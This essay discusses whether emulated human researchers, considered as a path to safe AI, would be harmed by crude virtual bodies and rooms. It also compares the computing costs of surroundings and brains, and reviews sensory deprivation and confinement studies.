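A ban on more advanced AI would remove the cheaper competitor to emulations. In Bradley and Saad's story, governments respond to a series of disasters by banning AI systems more advanced than the best model of 2030. Emulation research remains legal, and by 2080 scientists believe it is the most promising path to AI with general, human-level abilities. Such a ban would have to last for decades and include a large exception for emulations.

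People might also want emulations because they don't trust AI systems to check other AI systems. A copy of a respected researcher would start with human values and a known record. This advantage is easy to overstate, because inspecting and retraining an emulated brain may be harder than doing the same to an AI system, and someone who was trustworthy in ordinary life might not stay that way after being copied a thousand times and confined to a terminal.

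The strongest remaining reason applies when the question is what a particular person would conclude if she had much longer to think. Christiano's schemes of 2012 and 2016 both involve a question like this, and proving a general theorem wouldn't answer it. An AI system might still predict her answer without running her. An operator could also train a distilled emulation, a model that reproduces an emulation's behaviour with less computation and without its full biological detail. But a model that can imitate her next few sentences may not be able to imitate how her beliefs would change over twenty years. To get training examples of such changes, the operator might have to run the full emulation for those years, and would again have to decide what surroundings to give her.

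The surroundings matter more in these cases than they do for a theorem, because other people can check a proof even if its author was miserable, but they have no independent way to check what a healthy version of her would have decided. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* says that its author is less charitable when hungry. That might be a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but the capacity to feel hungry may also be part of what makes people care about others who have no food. The author also thinks best while walking or lying face down on a couch, and an operator who provided neither might get a different answer.

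## The case that crude surroundings would damage the mind

Engineers could test an early emulation in something like a video game, but Sandberg and Bostrom are more cautious about asking a person to live in one. They suggest that engineers may need convincing surroundings only where the lasting mental health of an emulated person or other mammal depends on them. They think a person could adapt to a merely adequate environment but would probably find it "confining" or lacking in stimulation.

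They give no evidence for this guess in that passage. Elsewhere they cite Zubek and Macneill (1966) for the claim that a lack of sensation or movement appears to cause intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. Their remark concerns the long term, so the case against crude surroundings is mostly about longer runs, such as two years on a proof, and hardly applies to short-lived spurs.

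### What a simple body leaves out

The case for harm is stronger for a crude virtual body than for a crude room. Sandberg later described to Gizmodo what a virtual body would have to supply, and several of his examples are things a video game doesn't have to simulate because the player's own body provides them.

Touch is one of them. Sandberg says that if objects didn't vibrate in response to our actions, we would lose much of our sense of what they are. An emulated researcher who put a mug down on a silent, rigid desk would see it touch the desk but feel no knock in her fingers. He also points out that seeing involves movement, as the eyes jump from one object to another. He thinks that simply projecting patterns onto the visual part of the brain would not match how people experience the world, which is a problem for Hanson's idea of sending lines and areas straight to the neurons.

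Emotions also depend partly on the body. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed that the brain uses bodily reactions to identify what it feels, and that these reactions help guide decisions. Sandberg gives the example of butterflies in the stomach, which make more of the mind aware that the person is nervous. An emulation without the fluttering would experience fear differently. If Damasio is right, this could affect research as well as comfort. A mathematician about to send off a proof might feel uneasy, reread the fourth lemma and find a gap. If her body model never produced the unease, she might send the proof with the gap still in it.

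Some of the evidence that bodies affect moods is weak. The Gizmodo article describes a 1988 experiment in which people holding a pen between their teeth, which forces a smile, responded more cheerfully to amusing material than people holding one between their lips. When 17 laboratories repeated the experiment in 2016, their combined results showed no such effect. The experiment is a poor reason to give an emulation a detailed face.

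The concern about body chemistry is harder to dismiss. Sandberg says that noradrenaline, serotonin and dopamine affect mood and thought, so engineers may not be able to leave them out. A rise in blood glucose tends to improve memory, and a build-up of adenosine makes people tired. An operator might be tempted to hold glucose and oxygen at ideal levels all day and leave out adenosine, but Sandberg says this might, at the very least, feel different.

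More spending wouldn't necessarily fix these omissions, because an operator can't supply a signal that nobody knows about. Sandberg expects most hormones to be easy to simulate, since they change over seconds or minutes and in fairly simple ways, but it is difficult to find out what controls their production. He is also unsure about gut bacteria, which may influence anxiety and mood, and suggests that people could learn more by altering their own bacteria before emulation.

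Sandberg thinks a virtual body needs far less detail than the emulated brain. He would leave out the spleen and the mechanics of every inch of intestine. He expects new emulations to spend an inordinate amount of time adjusting their bodies, perhaps with help from paid consultants. An emulated researcher could correct some of the operator's mistakes by asking for a different heartbeat or a heavier arm, but not if the operator had fixed these settings in advance to save trouble.

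### Distress, impairment and drift

Sandberg warns that a simulation that behaves nicely may still not have the right "feel". Someone could also feel well while reasoning badly. Critics of crude surroundings could be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

Distress means that the emulation suffers. Impairment means that she reasons worse, for instance by forgetting steps or missing errors. Drift means that her values and judgement move away from those of the person whose brain was emulated. These can occur separately. Many lonely mathematicians have proved theorems, and someone who has drunk three glasses of wine may be cheerful but make mistakes in algebra. After two years in a bare room, a researcher could be calm and think quickly, yet no longer care much about people outside it.

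Distress matters morally whatever the work is, but an operator who cares only about output could ignore it unless it led to one of the other two kinds of damage. Impairment is easier to notice, at least where the work has a right answer, because colleagues can check a proof and the operator can give the researcher puzzles with known solutions.

Drift is the hardest to detect, partly because people change anyway. A scientist who spends two years at a university also comes back with some new opinions. An emulated scientist should be compared with how she would have changed in conditions that she and the people relying on her would have endorsed, and nobody can observe that directly. Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion for emulating an individual is that the emulation's activity must resemble that of the original brain more than that of any other brain. An emulation could drift a long way and still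 meet this criterion, because she would probably resemble her former self more than she resembled any stranger.

Drift matters most when the operator chose a researcher because people trusted her values, as in Christiano's 2012 scheme for defining an AI's goal. It would also matter if she were deciding whether an AI system's plan was acceptable. Her verdict is useful because it reflects her values, so a gradual change in them removes the reason for asking her. Drift would hardly affect the worth of a proof, which other people can check.

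A fault that is trivial in one job can be disastrous in another. Small errors in a brain model might resemble a slight fever or mild drunkenness. An emulation in that state could still be a useful programmer, but few people would want her to decide what goals an AI should pursue.

### Two arguments that an emulation would drift

One argument comes from critics of indirect normativity, who worry about people spending a very long time deliberating in an ideal virtual environment. Social pressures within the group might go wrong, the people might talk themselves into an attractive but bad world, or they might become warped in ways nobody can yet predict. Outsiders can take precautions against the dangers they have thought of, but can't guarantee that these are the only ones.

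Defenders reply that the people inside could also take precautions, such as isolating part of the group, watching how its members change, and correcting the procedure before trusting its result. They argue that intelligent people inside would look for any problem that a critic can describe today. Critics answer that the people inside might notice a problem too late, after they had changed, and might by then approve of the change. Adding more people with different outlooks would help the group spot mistakes, but would also increase the scope for social pressure.

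This argument imagines a pleasant environment, so it doesn't directly show that poor surroundings are worse than rich ones. It suggests that people's values may depend on familiar conditions in ways they don't realise. A bare room is unfamiliar too, although it removes some temptations and, for a researcher working alone, most of the social pressure. But she also has no friend with her who might tell her that she has become strange. The operator could watch her messages for changes, but would see only what she chose to write.

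Strange conditions also make values harder to measure. In ordinary life, what a person says she wants, what she chooses and what she later regrets mostly agree, so it rarely matters which one an observer relies on. In a bare room they might conflict. An emulated researcher might say she loves her sister but stop writing to her and feel no regret. The operator would have to decide which of these to count as her values before deciding whether her values had drifted.

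The other argument is that the brain model may be incomplete. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, handles much of perception, language and planning. It is fairly uniform, so engineers may get it working before the rest. It is also easier to test, because engineers can tell whether an emulation has solved a problem more easily than whether she gets angry at the right moments. But hunger, fear and attachment depend heavily on deeper structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. People who discuss emulation as a route to safe AI warn that leaving these out would undermine the main reason to trust an emulation, which is that she has whatever makes humans care about one another.

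Shortcuts in modelling could have a similar effect more slowly. Suppose engineers don't know how some neurons change during learning, and use machine learning to find a rule that works well enough. The emulated person might match the original for half a minute, then gradually diverge because she no longer learns in a human way. Her early answers would be reassuring even though she was becoming a mind that nobody had meant to create.

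Both of these are faults in the brain rather than the surroundings, but the body links the two. The hypothalamus and brainstem receive much of their information from the body, including temperature, blood chemistry and the state of the heart. An operator could emulate both regions perfectly and then send them the same signals of a body at rest for months. It is unknown whether that would weaken someone's concern for other people. Sandberg and Bostrom note that people with spinal injuries do not lose their personal identity, which suggests that a mind can survive losing a great deal of bodily sensation. But those people still have faces, hormones and working nerves to many of their organs, so their experience is an imperfect guide to text-only surroundings.

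### One set of symptoms, two possible causes

Suppose an emulated researcher has spent six weeks in a plain virtual office. She has become listless, makes careless mistakes and has lost interest in her family. The office may be the cause, but a flawed brain model could produce all of these symptoms even in luxurious surroundings.

An emulation could be flawed in many ways. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom counted about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how groups of neurons respond. They also reported an estimate that researchers would find around 50 more transmitters. They think modeling all of these adjusting effects is probably crucial, since the effects influence mood, consciousness, learning and perception. If engineers left out one that helps to sustain interest in a task, the result might look exactly like boredom.

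The timing of the symptoms may not help much in telling whether the office or a flaw in the emulation caused them. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that engineers could probably ignore the growth of new neurons if an emulation only has to work faithfully for a few days. Some contacts between neurons change within hours or days, and the branches that carry them can grow or retract over months. A short test would miss an error in modelling these slow processes. The error would appear after several weeks, when a critic of the office would also expect monotony to take effect. A generic spinal cord is another possible cause, since months of near-paralysis could make anyone miserable.

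Engineers may also lack a theory to help them find the cause of a problem. Brain emulation is attractive partly because, as Sandberg and Bostrom explain, it requires detailed knowledge of the brain's parts but little understanding of how they produce intelligence or consciousness. Without that understanding, engineers would have trouble telling whether an emulated researcher's poor thinking came from a flaw in the emulation or from its surroundings.

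### Running the same mind in two rooms

Emulation makes it possible to separate these causes in a way that psychologists cannot with living people. The operator can save a researcher's state and start copies with the same brain, memories and mood, some in rich surroundings and others in poor ones. The operator would give every copy the same work, messages and amount of sleep, so that the surroundings were the only planned difference.

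The operator would need more than one copy in each setting. Sandberg and Bostrom expect emulations to behave differently from one another because of noise or chaos, in which tiny differences grow until they affect the whole system. Even three connected neurons can be chaotic. With 20 copies in each setting, the operator could see whether the gap between the groups was larger than the ordinary variation within them.

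Each kind of damage needs its own measure. The operator could measure distress by combining the copies' own reports with the activity of their stress systems, and impairment by giving them puzzles with known answers. To measure drift, the researcher could answer a long set of moral and practical dilemmas before the scan, and her copies could answer similar ones later. People who knew her well could then say which answers sounded like her, without knowing which setting each came from.

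If only the copies in poor surroundings deteriorated, that would show that the surroundings made a difference. It would not prove that they would harm a healthy brain, because a flawed brain model might be less able to cope with them. The operator could test this by repeating the comparison with a more detailed model of the same brain. Sandberg and Bostrom propose a similar check for emulations in general, in which engineers would use the most detailed model they can run as a standard and see how far a simpler one can depart from it before the effects become noticeable.

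The following invented figures give the average fall in puzzle scores after six subjective months.

| Brain model | Rich surroundings | Poor surroundings | Extra fall in poor surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less detailed | 2 points | 10 points | 8 points |
| More detailed | 1 point | 4 points | 3 points |

In this example, poor surroundings do some harm with either brain model. But 5 of the 8 extra points in the upper row disappear when the brain model improves, so most of the harm that seemed to come from the room also depended on flaws in the model. For the worst-off copies, a better brain model would cut the 10-point fall to 4, and better surroundings would cut it to 2. If scores had fallen equally in both settings, the most likely cause would be the brain model or something missing from both settings, such as an unknown signal from the gut. The operator should vary the body and the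 room separately, because a bare room might be harmless if the body is convincing, and a crude body might do harm even in a beautiful room.

Sandberg and Bostrom also point out that engineers could record sensory signals and feed the same recording to different versions of an emulation. This would make small differences between brain models easier to find. The method works best for brief tests, because a recording doesn't change when the emulated researcher turns her head.

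The comparison can show what two years in a bare room does to someone only if the operator runs copies for two subjective years. That takes about 17 and a half hours at a thousand times human speed, but early emulations may run more slowly than biological brains, in which case it would take more than two years. If the bare room is harmful, the test also harms the copies. An operator could begin with runs of a day, then a week, and stop at the first signs of trouble, but this would miss any damage that appeared only later.

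Drift would also be hard to assess. If copies in rich and poor surroundings came to different moral conclusions, the operator would know that surroundings affected their judgement but not which group to trust, since the critics of indirect normativity worry about rich surroundings as well. The operator could compare the copies' conclusions with the answers the researcher gave before the scan, but some differences might reflect things the researcher had learned since.

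### How much the replies answer

People do adapt to plain and uncomfortable places, and emulations may usually adapt too, a possibility that Sandberg and Bostrom leave open. Adaptation is a good reply to the claim that an emulation would suffer indefinitely, and a fair reply to the claim that her reasoning would keep getting worse. It is a much weaker reply to the concern about drift, because adapting is a kind of change. A researcher who at first misses other people's faces may feel better once she stops missing them, but she may also have become a worse judge of what other people need.

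Choosing people who tolerate plain settings would reduce distress. But someone who is content in a bare room for two years might drift mentally just as far as someone who hates it, and the operator would have less reason to check.

The most general reply is that nobody has observed a human emulation in any surroundings. Critics and the defenders who appeal to video games are both extrapolating from people with biological bodies. Fiction such as Egan's *Permutation City* has shaped intuitions on both sides but isn't evidence for either.

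Without direct evidence, it makes sense to consider the consequences of a wrong guess. If a plain office made a spur worse at checking code, the operator would probably notice the missed bugs and could restart from the saved state with a better office. But if the office slowly changed the values of someone whose conclusions were going to guide an AI, the operator might see only a confident, well-argued answer. In that case the paired runs would be worth doing even if damage seemed fairly unlikely.

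## What a body and a room cost next to a brain

An operator would take these risks with a researcher's mind mainly to save money. How much they save depends on how much computation a body and a room need compared with a brain. Estimates of both use floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), where an operation is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition. A trillion FLOPS is one TFLOPS.

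In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating convincing surroundings for all the senses would probably take several hundred TFLOPS (trillion arithmetic operations per second) for an emulation running at human speed. Only the fastest supercomputers at the time could have supplied that. Nvidia's H100 AI chip does about 67 TFLOPS of ordinary arithmetic, so a small rack of them would now be enough.

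### Sight, sound and touch

Sight takes most of the computation. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure comes from a 2006 proposal for a "graphics Turing test", which a computer would pass if viewers couldn't tell its pictures from a real scene. The proposed method traces huge numbers of random light paths around the room. At 30 pictures a second, it needs 518 to 1,037 TFLOPS, or about 17 to 35 trillion operations per picture. A processor doing 5 billion operations a second would take one to two hours per picture.

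This is probably too high for an emulation, because it assumes that the computer draws each picture in full. The operator needs to supply only the signals that the eyes would pick up, and human sight is sharp only near the centre of gaze. A picture 100 degrees wide and 100 degrees high, drawn throughout at the roughly 60 points per degree that the centre of the eye can make out, would have 36 million points, but each optic nerve has only about a million fibres. If the work fell in the same proportion, the lower estimate would drop from 518 TFLOPS to about 14 for each eye. The actual reduction would be smaller, since some of the work, such as keeping track of the objects in the room, doesn't depend on how many points the computer draws.

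Headset makers already use this trick, but they have to track the player's eyes with cameras. An operator can read the direction of gaze directly from the body model, because that model moves the eyes.

Sandberg and Bostrom give up to 16 TFLOPS for hearing, enough to solve the equations of air vibration throughout a room two metres long, wide and high. The computation needed grows with the room's volume, at 2 TFLOPS per cubic metre. An office of 50 cubic metres would take 100 TFLOPS, and a lecture hall of 1,000 cubic metres would take 2,000, more than all this section's other estimates for the surroundings combined. Engineers can avoid most of this computation by tracing sound along rays or beams, much as they trace light.

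Objects also have to make their own sounds. A basic model of a vibrating surface needs about 0.53 billion FLOPS for each point on it, so a mug with 1,000 points would take about half a TFLOPS while it rang. Sandberg and Bostrom think the same method could probably supply vibrations for touch. That would restore the knock the researcher feels in her fingers when she puts the mug down, with almost no extra computation.

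Touch takes a lot of computation because realistic contact may need a thousand or more updates a second, compared with 30 for sight, although only the patches of skin touching something need them. The remaining senses take less computation. Warmth needs little more than a temperature for each object, and smell changes slowly enough for a fairly simple model. Deciding which molecules to include is harder, since people have about 350 working types of smell receptor.

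### Checking the figure for the body

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a complete body would take about a hundred TFLOPS. They started from a 2005 simulation of 30 upper-limb muscles, built from a million small blocks of tissue. One processor running at a few billion FLOPS took 240 seconds to calculate each frame. They multiplied the computing requirement by 20 to cover the roughly 600 muscles of the whole body.

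The answer also depends on the number of frames per second. Taking "a few billion" as 3 billion, and using the same 30 frames a second as for sight, gives:

240 × (3 × 10^9) × 20 × 30 ≈ 4.3 × 10^14 FLOPS

That is about 430 TFLOPS, four times the published figure. On the same assumptions, a hundred TFLOPS would render only about seven frames a second. But if the processor actually ran at 1 billion FLOPS, the total would be 144 TFLOPS, so the published figure is a reasonable rough estimate.

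An emulated researcher wouldn't need most of this detail, because she feels how far a muscle has stretched but not where each of its blocks has moved. Sandberg and Bostrom also describe a body model with 200 rigid bones and more than 300 ways of moving, which ran on an ordinary workstation. Simple models of breathing and blood oxygen could add the effects of exertion. The muscle simulation takes many thousands of times more computing power than this simpler body, and nobody knows how much of that extra power an operator would need for the body to feel right.

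Software for simulating bodies has improved since 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues point to OpenSim, which models muscles and skeletons in detail, and MuJoCo, a physics engine popular in robotics and designed to simulate contact quickly and reliably. Such engines can also run on GPUs, which is convenient for an operator who already runs the brain model on them.

Without any shortcuts, the separate estimates add up to between about 630 TFLOPS (518 for sight, 16 for hearing and 100 for the body) and nearly 1,500 TFLOPS (with the higher figures for sight and the body). The comparisons below use 1,000 TFLOPS, or 10^15 FLOPS, which is more than an operator would need with even the obvious shortcuts. It wouldn't cover surroundings that pass the closest inspection, which Hanson concedes may take many times as much computing power as the brain.

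### What the brain costs

Estimates for the brain vary much more, because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures run from 10^15 FLOPS, for a model that treats groups of neurons as single units, to 10^30 for one that tracks where proteins are inside cells, and higher still for one that tracks single molecules. They thought an emulation would most likely work at around the level of a network of simple spiking neurons, which needs 10^18 FLOPS in their table, or a model of the electrical activity in each part of each neuron, which needs 10^22.

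The first of these may contain an error, because the table gives 10^15 connections, 10 operations for each, and 1,000 steps a second, which multiply to 10^19.

Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", but work through two simplified cases as reference points. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments and lets each synapse, the contact between two neurons, grow temporarily stronger or weaker with use. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repository*, published the data behind the estimates. A forum analysis from 2026 quotes these figures from it for a human brain running in real time:

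- 86 billion neurons × 3.45 million operations a second ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOPS
- 170 trillion synapses × 80,000 operations a second ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOPS

The synapses account for 98% of the total computation. Each update takes only about eight operations, but the software updates all 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second.

Even this model leaves out non-neuronal cells, hormones and other chemicals that adjust groups of neurons, and long-term changes in the synapses. An emulated researcher without those changes couldn't form new memories, so she would be useless for a proof that took even an afternoon. According to a guess in the forum analysis, adding long-term learning would roughly double both the computation and the memory required.

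### Updating only the busy synapses

Most of those updates are unnecessary. If a neuron fires about once a second, each of its outgoing synapses transmits nothing new in 9,999 of every 10,000 steps. Event-driven software leaves a synapse alone until a spike arrives, then works out how it has changed since the last spike in a single calculation. This takes about 100 operations per spike, according to the forum analysis. At one spike a second, the synapse therefore needs about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

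The compute needed for the whole brain falls by a factor of less than 800, because simulating the neurons still takes 3 × 10^17 FLOPS and passing spikes between chips takes time. Including this overhead and long-term learning, the analysis estimates a total of 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOPS. The estimate is rough, and its author produced it partly with an AI model. Its largest unknown is the overhead of passing spikes between thousands of chips.

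Sandberg and Bostrom were less hopeful about this event-driven method. They calculated that a neuron with 10,000 incoming synapses, each carrying one spike a second, would need an update about every 0.1 milliseconds anyway, so the method would save nothing. Their calculation assumes that ordinary software already does no work on a synapse until a spike reaches it. The newer model gives every synapse its own changing state and updates it at each step, so the event-driven method can avoid far more work. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect large savings, but warn that these shrink in dense networks where neurons fire often.

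Joseph Carlsmith reached a much lower figure in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, but he was asking a different question: how much computing power would be enough to match what the brain can do. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation, and his central figure was about 10^15 FLOPS. That figure is for doing the same tasks as well as a brain does, by any method, so it doesn't show that anyone could run a particular person on so little computing power.

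### The surroundings as a share of the bill

The next table compares 10^15 FLOPS of surroundings with the compute for each of these brains. The last column gives the most an operator could save by removing the surroundings altogether.

| Brain model | FLOPS for the brain | Surroundings relative to the brain | Largest possible saving on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical activity in each part of each neuron | 10^22 | 0.00001% | 0.00001% |
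| Five compartments per neuron, every synapse updated at every step | 1.4 × 10^19 | 0.007% | 0.007% |
| Simple spiking neurons | 10^18 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Five compartments, event-driven, with long-term learning | 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 | 0.1% to 0.3% | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| Distilled emulation at Carlsmith's figure | 10^15 | 100% | 50% |

For every model that copies the brain's biology at the level of neurons, simulating the surroundings takes less than half of one percent as much computing power as simulating the brain. The surroundings would need as much as a brain that takes 10^18 only if the allowance of 10^15 for them were a thousand times too low.

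The comparison is similar in dollars. The forum analysis estimates that one emulation at human speed would need about 20,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 10,000 to 40,000. Renting 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour. The surroundings would need 15 chips and cost $30 an hour.

Running continuously for two years, the brain would cost about $700 million and the surroundings about $526,000. A game-quality office that kept one whole chip busy would cost $2 an hour, or about $35,000 over the two years. Replacing that office with text-only surroundings would save at most $35,000, less than the cost of running the brain for one hour.

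If the researcher sleeps eight hours a night, running the brain model during those hours costs $320,000, far more than the $480 for convincing surroundings during the other 16 hours.

An emulated companion running at the same speed would add another $40,000 an hour, while an AI companion would cost far less. The forum analysis assumes that a leading AI model occupies 8 to 16 H100s. An AI companion with those chips to itself would cost $16 to $32 an hour, about as much as the convincing room, and less if it shared them with other users.

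Even so, an emulated researcher would cost 200 times as much as a senior professional, whose time the same analysis values at about $200 an hour. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports that Jacob Cannell of the computing company Vast.ai argued that emulation, including both the scan and the running costs, would have to cost no more than advanced AI to be viable. A large fall in the cost of the brain might meet this condition, but it would also make the room a larger share of the total cost.

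### If the brain becomes cheaper

The surroundings cost 1% as much as the brain if the brain needs 10^17 FLOPS, and 10% as much if it needs 10^16. At 10^15 FLOPS, the brain and the surroundings each need 15 chips and cost $30 an hour, so removing the surroundings would halve the total cost. Even the one-chip office would add nearly 7% to the cost of the brain.

Training a distilled emulation is the most likely way to do without simulated surroundings. If the brain divides neatly into regions, engineers could train a replacement for each region on its recorded activity, which would quickly supply a great deal of data. Such a model might still need signals from eyes and skin, and therefore surroundings. If engineers could use only the researcher's outward behaviour, they would have far less data per hour. But a model trained only on what she read and typed would take no visual input, so it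 would not need a simulated room.

Training the distilled model might be very expensive. Running the full emulation at human speed for a year, to show how her beliefs change, would cost about $350 million for the brain and about $260,000 for convincing surroundings. The surroundings would be a trivial share of the cost while the distilled model was learning its habits from her, and would become a large share only after that year.

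The surroundings could also come to need less computation. The figures for sight are based on calculating paths of light by brute force, and an operator could train a network to produce a similar picture with less work. A comparison that cuts the brain's computation a thousandfold but keeps the 2008 figure for the room therefore exaggerates the room's share.

### Memory and idle processors

The estimate of 20,000 chips depends more on memory than on arithmetic. The brain model has to keep the state of every synapse in the fast memory attached to the processors, and each H100 has only 80 gigabytes. In the central case, the model needs about 2 million gigabytes, which would fill the memory of roughly 20,000 to 25,000 chips. The arithmetic alone would need only about 5,000 chips.

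Even the 2 million gigabytes depends on deleting many of the weakest synapses, and nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work properly afterwards. Without the deletion, the operator would need about 40,000 chips, and the room's share of the cost would halve, to less than 0.04%.

About three quarters of the arithmetic capacity would therefore be idle in the central case. The surroundings might use some of it, so their true extra cost could be well below $30 an hour. They would need memory too, but a room that filled one chip's memory would take only 1/25,000 as much as the brain. The main difficulty is timing, because a processor that is free on average may be busy when the next picture is due.

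Connecting the room to the brain should also be cheap. Michael Andregg of Fathom Radiant told a Foresight Institute workshop that estimates of the cost of emulation often overlook communication within the brain, and that networking equipment cost about $10 per gigabit per second. Sending one bit every millisecond to each fibre in both optic nerves would take about 2 gigabits per second, so the equipment linking the virtual room to the brain's visual system would cost about $20.

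Hardware trends may reduce the room's share further. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processor speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the rate at which processors can fetch data from memory has grown only 1.6-fold. Over ten years, these rates compound to 243-fold and about tenfold. If memory continued to limit the brain model while arithmetic limited the surroundings, the surroundings would take less computing time relative to the brain. This is only a tendency, since drawing a detailed scene also requires fetching a lot of data.

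### Running faster or slower

The computing power needed to run a brain and its surroundings rises and falls with their speed. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) adds Hanson's point that a brain needs about the same amount of memory at any speed.

At human speed, memory is the limit and processors sit idle, so the operator could run the brain somewhat faster at little extra cost. According to the forum analysis, the same 20,000 chips could reach about five times human speed. The brain would then cost $8,000 per subjective hour. The surroundings would need 75 chips instead of 15, but each subjective hour would take only 12 minutes, so they would still cost $30 per subjective hour. Their share of the cost would rise from 0.075% to nearly 0.4%.

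Much higher speeds would need different hardware. All the chips have to finish each 0.1-millisecond step before any can start the next. At ten times human speed, they would have 10 microseconds for each step, but the arithmetic alone takes about 11. At the thousandfold speed that Hanson expects of a typical emulation, each step would have to finish in 0.1 microseconds, less time than a message takes to cross the network and return. On hardware that could run that fast, computation would probably be the main cost of both brain and room, and speeding up would no longer change the ratio of their costs.

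Early emulations may well be slow. The largest existing simulation of this type used 14,000 GPUs for 86 billion simplified neurons and ran at about 1/120 of real time. At that speed, surroundings that require 10^15 FLOPS in real time would need only about 8 TFLOPS, an eighth of the capacity of one H100.

Slowing an emulation down saves less on the brain. Grace reports that Hanson used the prices of computing and memory to work out the slowest speed worth running, and that his middle estimate was a ten-billionth of human speed. Memory costs less than computation until an emulation runs that slowly. But an emulation running in real time needs the scarce memory on the chips, and one slowed a thousandfold would still occupy all 20,000 chips if the operator left it there. To retire a spur cheaply, the operator would also have to move it to slower, cheaper storage. The spur's surroundings would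 cost about three cents an hour.

### Sharing a room and designing it

Researchers who work in the same virtual office can share part of its cost. The software calculates how the furniture moves and how daylight falls on the walls only once, but it must calculate a separate view and body for each person. If 60% of the $30 pays for the room and 40% for the individual, ten people sharing the office would each cost $13.80 an hour, with $12 for their own view and body and $1.80 for a tenth of the room.

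Spurs started from the same state all see the same picture at first, so the operator can calculate it once. The savings are limited because as soon as one spur looks out of the window, the operator has to calculate a new view for her. The spurs can still share any calculation that doesn't depend on what they do. If working out how light falls on the fixed parts of the office took 1,000 chip-hours, it would cost $2,000 once, or $2 each for a thousand spurs.

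Designing the surroundings may cost more than computing them for a long time. Ten thousand hours of work on an office and a body model, at $200 an hour, would cost $2 million. A researcher would have to use convincing surroundings for about 67,000 hours, or more than seven years, before computing them cost as much. Running her brain would cost that much in 50 hours. Divided among a thousand researchers, the design would cost $2,000 each, about as much as running one brain for three minutes.

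## What monotony and isolation do to people

Current estimates suggest that an operator would save little by choosing sparse surroundings, but even a small saving might be worthwhile if a plain room did no harm. Nobody has kept a person for months with only words to perceive. The nearest evidence comes from volunteers who lay in dark or featureless cubicles, prisoners in solitary confinement, and crews who spent a year or more shut in together.

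These settings combine four factors to different degrees: little to see, hear and touch; lack of company; no control over conditions or over when to leave; and the expectation of harm, which can produce symptoms by itself. Zuckerman, Persky and colleagues (1968), in *Responses to confinement*, investigated a similar list, with restricted movement in place of lack of control. An emulated researcher in text-only surroundings would have little to perceive, but the operator could supply company, control and reassurance, so it matters which factor causes the harm.

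### Paid to do nothing

Zubek (1972), in *Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada*, traces the first sensory deprivation experiments to 1951. The psychologist Donald Hebb and his group at McGill University wanted to understand the "brainwashing" of prisoners in the Korean War and why people who watch radar screens for hours stop noticing things.

Bexton, Heron and Scott published the first results in 1954. They paid 22 male students $20 a day to lie on a comfortable bed in a lit cubicle, with breaks for meals and the toilet (Lloyd, Lewis and colleagues, 2011, *A qualitative analysis of sensory phenomena induced by perceptual deprivation*). Translucent goggles let in light but no shapes. Gloves and cardboard cuffs dulled the sense of touch, and a U-shaped pillow and the hum of fans masked other sounds. Many of the students hoped to use the quiet to plan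 a term paper or their research, as an emulated researcher might, but many lasted only two or three days.

The students slept for the first few hours, then grew bored and restless, and began to whistle, sing and feel around the cubicle. Later they became irritable and childlike. They had trouble concentrating and did worse on tests of word-finding and arithmetic, though not at repeating strings of digits. Many hallucinated, seeing anything from simple dots to whole landscapes. Time's *Twilight of the Brain* reported that one student watched a set of gigantic false teeth float down a river on a raft, and that another felt pellets from a tiny rocket ship hit his arm. The visions stopped as soon as the students left, but headaches and clumsy handwriting sometimes lasted a day.

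The images went away when a student did multiplication in his head. Someone absorbed in a proof might therefore see fewer of them than someone with nothing to do.

*Sensory Deprivation*, an early review, concluded that a stable mind depends on adequate perceptual contact with the outside world. If that were true without qualification, it would be a decisive argument against text-only surroundings.

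### An ordinary room with an alarm button

Orne and Scheibe (1964) suspected that people in some of these experiments had learned from the setup what to feel. Experimenters had asked volunteers to sign forbidding release forms and given them "panic buttons" to press if they couldn't bear it. Orne and Scheibe kept the forms and buttons but removed the deprivation.

Twenty male students each spent four hours alone in a small, well-lit room with a desk, two comfortable chairs, a sandwich, iced water and some optional sums. They could walk about and hear voices, cars and birdsong. An experimenter in a white coat first asked ten of them about fainting and dizziness, with a tray labelled "Emergency Tray" in full view. He had them sign a release form and showed them a red button marked "Emergency Alarm". He told the other ten they were a control group and could leave by knocking on the window.

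The students with the alarm button did worse on 13 of 14 measures. Only six differences were statistically significant, even by a lenient standard, but in a test combining all 14, the probability that chance alone would produce such a gap was about one in a thousand. Some of the students reported seeing the walls waver or objects move on the desk. After the first hour the students with the button became markedly restless, while most of the control group rested or did sums. One student pressed the button, and one member of the control group was upset enough to knock three minutes before the end.

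The study is small, and the experimenter who judged the students' symptoms knew which group they were in. Orne and Scheibe stressed that it can't show what real sensory restriction does, because nobody in it experienced any. Their critique fits the first McGill results poorly. According to a reviewer quoted by Zubek, neither the experimenters nor the students had expected hallucinations. The McGill students also couldn't easily see shapes that the experimenters suggested to them.

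Still, the result suggests that a long list of possible mental injuries, followed by a prominent emergency button, could make an emulated researcher's first afternoon much worse than the room itself would. The operator can avoid this without removing the exit, because the control group had one too.

By 1991, sensory restriction had come to be widely regarded as beneficial, under the gentler name of Restricted Environmental Stimulation (Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill, *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues*). Someone who lies in a dark tank for an hour to relax has very different expectations from someone who has just signed a release form in a psychiatric hospital.

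### Four days in the dark

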